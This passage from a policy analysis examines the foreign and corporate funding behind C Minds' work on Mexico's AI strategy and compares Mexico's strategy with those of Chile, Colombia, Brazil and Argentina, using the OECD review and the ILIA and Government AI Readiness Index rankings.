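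The project is part of a wider move by C Minds into conservation. Its founder, Constanza Gómez Mont, heads NaturaTech LAC, an initiative begun in 2024 to speed up the use of new technology for protecting biodiversity in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to her ITIF biography. The Eon Resilience Lab launched a spin-off called the Eon Institute. C Minds still works on AI policy; its 2025 profile for the Paris Peace Forum includes designing digital policies and ethical frameworks.

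### Whose interests the work represents

The most direct criticism of foreign funding comes from Ricaurte and colleagues, nine Mexican specialists in AI research and policy. Some had represented Mexico in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and others belonged to a feminist AI research network. They name C Minds as the consultancy that wrote the 2018 report with Oxford Insights but do not accuse it of misconduct.

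They write that funding from the British Embassy led several people or organisations to question the legitimacy of a national strategy with foreign backing, and they list this among the reasons why the government did not adopt the 2020 Agenda. They do not name the critics or make clear whether their claim is that the embassy paid for the 2020 Agenda itself or only for the 2018 report that preceded it.

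Ricaurte and colleagues, who are outside critics, had kept a copy of the 2018 strategy, which the OECD could not obtain. In their view, it concentrated on commerce and industry. That would fit the Prosperity Fund's economic aims, but a Mexican government could easily have had the same priorities without British help.

Their complaint about participation is better supported. They write that the 2020 Agenda involved too few human-rights experts and organisations representing people AI might harm. By 2024 the national debate still left out Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, migrants and workers in the digital economy, among others. They criticise ANIA, which a Mexican senator had promoted, for a similar failure. This suggests the problem had more to do with whom the organisers invited than with where the money came from.

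The authors declare that they received no funding for the document and had no economic or political interests that could affect their objectivity. However, one of them, Salma Jalife, had co-written a set of AI principles that the document reviews alongside the work of IA2030Mx and ANIA.

*Transparencia Algoritmica 2025* (2025), by the Mexican digital-rights organisation R3D, contrasts a human-rights framework with risk-based approaches and covers the conflict between transparency and trade secrets. If people have a right to an explanation, a company cannot withhold one just because it is expensive, which makes Open Loop's advice on viability harder to defend. But R3D's argument is about AI regulation in general and is not a criticism of C Minds.

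Supporters of the early work have several replies. Zapata and Gomez-Mont argue that AI strategies need both public and private funding. In Mexico, the 2018 strategy had no known budget and the next government pursued austerity, so refusing British money might have meant having no report. The report also drew on interviews with experts from several sectors, including civil society. These interviews are a reasonable answer to the charge that Britain dictated the conclusions, but a weaker one to the complaint about participation, since experts are rarely the people most exposed to harm. The results of both policy projects are public, so readers can judge the recommendations, though not whether a funder ruled out other options earlier.

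There is no direct evidence that a funder changed C Minds' conclusions in any of the three projects. The conflict of interest was greatest in Open Loop, where Meta organised the test, helped write the draft rule and could have been subject to a similar rule. It was smaller in the 2018 report because the embassy's role was public and Mexican officials could reject the advice.

### What C Minds discloses

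C Minds names its collaborators project by project. For example, it credits the German development agency GIZ and Mexico's foreign ministry as collaborators on ImpactIA, a series of online sessions about AI for public officials, but does not state how much either contributed. The founder's biography at ITIF lists the Inter-American Development Bank, the British government, IUCN and GIZ as partners, but does not identify any of them as funders.

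It is unclear whether C Minds publishes accounts or a full list of funders. Neither appears in the profiles, interviews and project descriptions that make up most of the public record on the organisation. Without these documents, outsiders cannot work out how much of its income comes from Meta or foreign governments, or whether it could afford to lose one of these funders. The British government disclosed the only specific sum that is public, the £74,980 for Oxford Insights.

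## Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Argentina compared with Mexico

Colombia and Argentina finished AI strategies in 2019, and Brazil and Chile followed in 2021. All four strategies came later than Mexico's, but the governments published texts that outsiders could check. Each national government wrote its own strategy, while outside experts, companies and civil-society groups advised or answered consultations. None of the four gave an outside coalition the job of carrying the work from one government to the next, which IA2030Mx took on in Mexico.

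The OECD review of 2022 compared what the region's strategies contained. Its results for the four countries give a baseline:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Chile | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and specific actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable goals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible bodies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time frames | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Funding mechanisms | No | No | No | Yes |
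| Monitoring instrument | No | No | No | Yes |

The reviewers judged documents and warned that a good action plan does not guarantee that a government will carry it out. Events since then partly support that warning. Brazil had the weakest text of the four but later produced one of the region's largest investment plans.

### Chile

Chile's science ministry drew up the National AI Policy with a committee of outside experts, regional workshops and a public consultation. President Sebastián Piñera's government issued it in October 2021, less than five months before leaving office. Mexico had launched its strategy nine months before a change of government, so Chile's policy had even less time to become established.

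Gabriel Boric's left-wing government, which took over from Piñera's conservative one in March 2022, kept Chile's AI policy and updated it in May 2024. The same month, it sent Congress an AI bill that would sort systems by risk and ban the most dangerous uses, much like the European Union's law. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

The policy probably survived partly because it belonged to a ministry with permanent staff and its action plan named a body responsible for each action, so Boric's officials inherited a list of assigned tasks. When López Obrador took office in Mexico, by contrast, his officials were left with five broad actions that had been run from his predecessor's office.

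There is also some evidence that the Chilean government has put AI oversight into practice. El Economista's *México carece de auditorías y evaluaciones de riesgos para la IA gubernamental* (2026) describes an OECD assessment of 2023 and 2024 that covered three controls on government AI: risk assessments before use, audits afterwards, and internal review committees. Chile had all three and Mexico had only the committees, although the data predate the agency that wrote the 2026 Plan. Only 11 of the 36 OECD members assessed carried out audits, so Chile was ahead of most of them on this measure. The controls may not have come from the 2021 policy, but they are the kind of result a strategy is supposed to produce.

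The OECD review found that Chile's policy concentrated on industry and gave less attention to AI in the public sector than other strategies in the region did. The policy had no funding mechanism in 2022 and still had no dedicated budget in 2026.

A third government, led by José Antonio Kast, took office in March 2026. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, spoke at the launch of a regional AI index that October. According to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), she praised the country's efforts so far and said the government was considering a move into semiconductors. Her remarks suggest continuing interest in AI, but it is too early to tell whether Kast's government will carry out its predecessors' policy.

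### Colombia

Colombia used an existing planning tool, the policy documents approved by CONPES, a council of ministers that the president chairs. These documents assign actions, deadlines and money to particular agencies, and the national planning department tracks progress. They are not laws, and a new government can replace them, but the system for writing and monitoring them stays in place.

Iván Duque's government approved CONPES 3975, Colombia's policy on digital transformation and AI, in November 2019. It was the only strategy in the OECD comparison with clear funding mechanisms and a monitoring instrument.

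Outsiders had a defined but limited role in Colombia's AI policy. In October 2021 the government launched an expert mission on AI with CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank. Its ten Colombian and foreign members had to make recommendations on AI's effects on jobs and skills and on its use against climate change. They were advising on a policy the state already had, whereas IA2030Mx was trying to supply the policy itself.

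Gustavo Petro, a left-wing opponent of Duque, became president in August 2022. His government approved a new AI policy, CONPES 4144, in February 2025, with 106 actions and about 479 billion pesos through 2030. It came more than five years after the first document, so Colombia's attention to AI policy was uneven despite the continuity. But Petro's officials could use the same procedure as Duque's, and the second document was more specific to AI than the first.

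Colombia changed presidents again in August 2026. Two months later TeleSemana reported that Colombia and Brazil were the only countries in the region with budgets for their AI strategies. The underlying data may predate the handover.

### Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro's science ministry published Brazil's strategy in April 2021 after an online public consultation. The OECD reviewers found only one measurable goal in it, to use AI in at least 12 public services by 2022. The strategy named no responsible bodies and set no general time frames.

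Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government, which took office in January 2023, wrote a separate investment plan instead of fixing Brazil's 2021 AI strategy. The plan, presented in July 2024, proposed spending about 23 billion reais over four years on computing, training, public services and business. Government interest in AI policy therefore continued, but the 2021 strategy had little to do with the new plan.

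Vazquez (2026), in *¿Puede México construir una estrategia propia de IA*, reports that Brazil announced an investment of 2.3 billion reais, about 444 million dollars, in projects with both Chinese and American companies. That equals a tenth of the 2024 total, but it is unclear whether it is part of that total. Érika Ruiz Sandoval, an international relations scholar at Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana, thinks Mexico would struggle to balance the two powers in this way because its economy is so closely tied to the United States. She also blames planning in six-year presidential terms, which makes it hard to build technology that takes decades to develop.

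According to TeleSemana, Brazil already has 92% of the region's capacity in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil.

Civil society had a more direct route into Brazil's AI bill than into the strategy. A commission of legal experts held public hearings and drafted the bill in 2022. The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024, but the lower house had not approved it by the end of 2025. The regional chapter of the Government AI Readiness Index, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), lists Brazil among the countries with an AI law, which seems to be a mistake. The chapter also reports that Brazil opened the region's first dedicated AI sandbox and chose three companies to use it in October 2025.

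### Argentina

Argentina's case is the most like Mexico's. Mauricio Macri's government completed a National AI Plan in 2019 and left office that December.

The OECD review describes 11 areas of work in the plan, including a public supercomputer cluster and an AI Innovation Lab that government and private organisations would run together. The plan set measurable goals and assigned a responsible body to each area, though not to individual actions. It had no funding mechanism and no way of monitoring progress.

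Alberto Fernández's government had little political reason to promote a plan that its opponents had finished in their last weeks in office. In 2022, the OECD reviewers still treated the plan as Argentina's strategy but cautioned that some strategies in the region might no longer be in effect. Iida and colleagues write that Javier Milei's current government has promised to update the plan. It is seven years old and has no budget, so it has probably lapsed in practice.

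Argentina's experience suggests that an official author and a well-organised text were not enough for a strategy to survive a change of government. Chile's policy also appeared late in a presidential term and lacked funding, but the next government adopted it. The incoming government's attitude seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the document. This makes the failure in Mexico look less like a fault specific to C Minds or its coalition. However, Chile and Colombia had ministries or planning bodies that could sustain a policy within the state, and the Mexican model offered no substitute for them.

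### What the indexes measure

Two rankings often appear in arguments about whether Mexico has fallen behind. The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) scores countries from 0 to 100 on three dimensions: enabling factors such as infrastructure and skills; research, development and adoption; and governance. The 2026 edition covers 20 countries. The Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 countries and measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, with 69 indicators grouped into six pillars.

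The ILIA scores in the table come from Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial*. The other figures come from the corrected 2025 Readiness Index, which Oxford Insights issued in January 2026 after finding errors in the December 2025 version.

| | ILIA 2026 score (place) | Readiness Index 2025 place | Policy capacity | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
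| Chile | 71.4 (1st) | 50th | 92.5 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Brazil | 68.4 (2nd) | 22nd | 88.0 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Colombia | 56.8 (4th) | 64th | 80.5 | 67.1 | 50.3 |
| Argentina | 55.6 (6th) | 56th | 73.0 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Mexico | 52.0 (8th) | 77th | 35.0 | 67.6 | 32.2 |

Mexico comes last of the five in both, but its weakness in the Readiness Index is concentrated in two pillars, policy capacity and resilience. It scores almost 49 points below the average of the other four countries on policy capacity, which covers a clear national vision for AI, the resources behind it and international cooperation. It is 29 points below on resilience, or how well a government manages the risks and disruption that AI brings. The gap on the remaining four pillars is between 3 and 11 points, and Mexico scores higher than Chile on governance.

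Mexico's low score for policy capacity is to be expected if two governments in a row had no working AI strategy. But the pillar is a poor test of whether governments carry out their strategies. Argentina, for example, scores 73 with an old plan and no budget. Mexico's score may well rise in the next edition because the 2026 Plan now exists, even if the government does little with it.

ILIA has similar limits. Universities, internet access and companies' use of AI all affect a country's score, so a high rank does not show that its strategy worked. TeleSemana reports that 85% of the countries, which would be 17 of the 20, have national strategies, but only two have budgets for them. Chile leads the index without such a budget. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) also reports that strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

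Mexico's ILIA score rose by about five points from 47.03 in 2025 (Hora Cero's figure), while Colombia's rose by only one, according to *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026). The 2026 edition added a measure of how affordable paid AI tools are and widened its measures of computing and skills, so some of the change may be due to the new method. El Imparcial's *México se posiciona en el octavo lugar de inteligencia artificial* (2026) attributes Mexico's place in the middle group of countries to limits in research, technical development and professional training.

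Both publishers have interests of their own. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates ILIA with the UN's economic commission for the region, and Chile has come first in all four editions. The commission's involvement gives some protection against bias. The 2025 edition, *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025), also had contributors from elsewhere, including the Mexican specialist Salma Jalife. The Readiness Index, however, puts Brazil well ahead of Chile.

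Oxford Insights publishes the Readiness Index and co-wrote the 2018 report with C Minds. Oxford Insights also advises governments on AI, so it benefits when they worry about their rank. The index's advisory council includes Yolanda Martínez, now at the World Bank, who ran Mexico's federal digital strategy office in 2018. None of this seems to have helped Mexico's ranking, but it is a reason not to treat the index as an independent assessment of what followed the 2018 report.

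Rankings can also distort policy. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, compares seven leading indexes and finds that they diverge partly because of unclear definitions, missing data and time lags. It warns that countries might "invest for the index" instead of building capability, and argues that some rankings miss Latin American strengths in digital government.

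The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) used the Readiness Index in its September 2026 comparison of Mexico with nine other middle-income countries, including Brazil, Colombia, India and Nigeria. El Economista reports that six of the ten, including Mexico, had documented activity in every category of AI policy that the OECD tracks. But Mexico scored lowest of the ten on policy capacity, resilience, and the development and spread of AI. These scores are the same Oxford Insights figures, so CIGI's study does not independently confirm them.

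CIGI also used an International Monetary Fund index that measures how prepared an economy is for AI, based on its digital infrastructure and labour market. Mexico came second of the ten, just behind Thailand. Together, the two results suggest that Mexico's main problem is in government and that its economy is comparatively well placed.

### Mexico's fall from 22nd to 68th

In a 2024 blog post, the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, wrote that Mexico had fallen from 22nd in the Readiness Index in 2018 to 68th in 2023, and attributed the fall to the lack of a national strategy. The post also announced a joint project on AI in Mexico with the Eon Institute, C Minds' spin-off, so it is not a fully independent source.

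Mexico's two rankings are not comparable. The first edition ranked only the 35 countries then in the OECD, so 22nd place was in the bottom half. The 2023 *Government AI Readiness Index*, by Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, covered 193 governments. Mexico ranked ahead of 13 countries in the first edition and 125 in the later one, which was a larger share of the field.

That improvement is also misleading, because most of the countries added later were poorer than the OECD's members. A fairer comparison includes only the original 35 countries, among which Mexico fell from 22nd to last by the 2025 edition. Slovakia, the next lowest, ranked 73rd overall.

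Part of Mexico's decline in the rankings may come from changes in Oxford Insights' method. Editions before 2025 measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, which is narrower than what the current edition measures. Mexico fell far enough within the group that its position probably did worsen, but the rankings don't show how much of that decline came from abandoning the 2018 strategy.

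### C Minds' influence outside Mexico

There is little sign that the other four governments copied Mexico. The OECD review does not trace any other country's strategy to Mexico's. Officials elsewhere could have learned from the public 2018 report or by talking to the people involved, but they could not easily have borrowed from the strategy because even the OECD could not obtain its text. They also did not adopt Mexico's continuity model.

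Mexico's 2018 strategy also aimed at regional leadership, partly through a working group on emerging technologies in the network of Latin American digital-government agencies. In 2022 the OECD found that governments in the region cooperated on digital matters but still had no shared AI strategy or commitment.

Outside Mexico, C Minds has contributed most clearly by providing information. In 2020 Gomez-Mont and co-authors published a survey of AI for social good in Latin America and the Caribbean, with profiles of 12 countries, through the Inter-American Development Bank. The OECD review cites it as a source for Ecuador's discussions of AI with universities, industry and civil society. Reviewers found the survey useful, but the citation does not show that Ecuador or any other government changed its policy because of it.

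Gomez-Mont writes in her World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, that C Minds was helping to develop fAIr LAC, the development bank's programme for responsible AI, and that it co-founded the programme's branch in the Mexican state of Jalisco. She also lists co-founding a Latin American circle of the ethical standards initiative run by the engineering association IEEE. The bank has worked directly with governments, for example on a roadmap for a strategy in Costa Rica, but the OECD's description of that work does not mention C Minds.

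Gomez-Mont's most prominent role was in the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. This is the most plausible way C Minds could have influenced policy in one of the four countries. The recommendation later affected policy in Chile, which used UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness to apply it and drew on the results when updating its national AI policy in 2024. But the expert group had 24 members, and governments renegotiated its draft before UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021. It would take drafting records or testimony from other members to show which provisions, if any, were there because of her.
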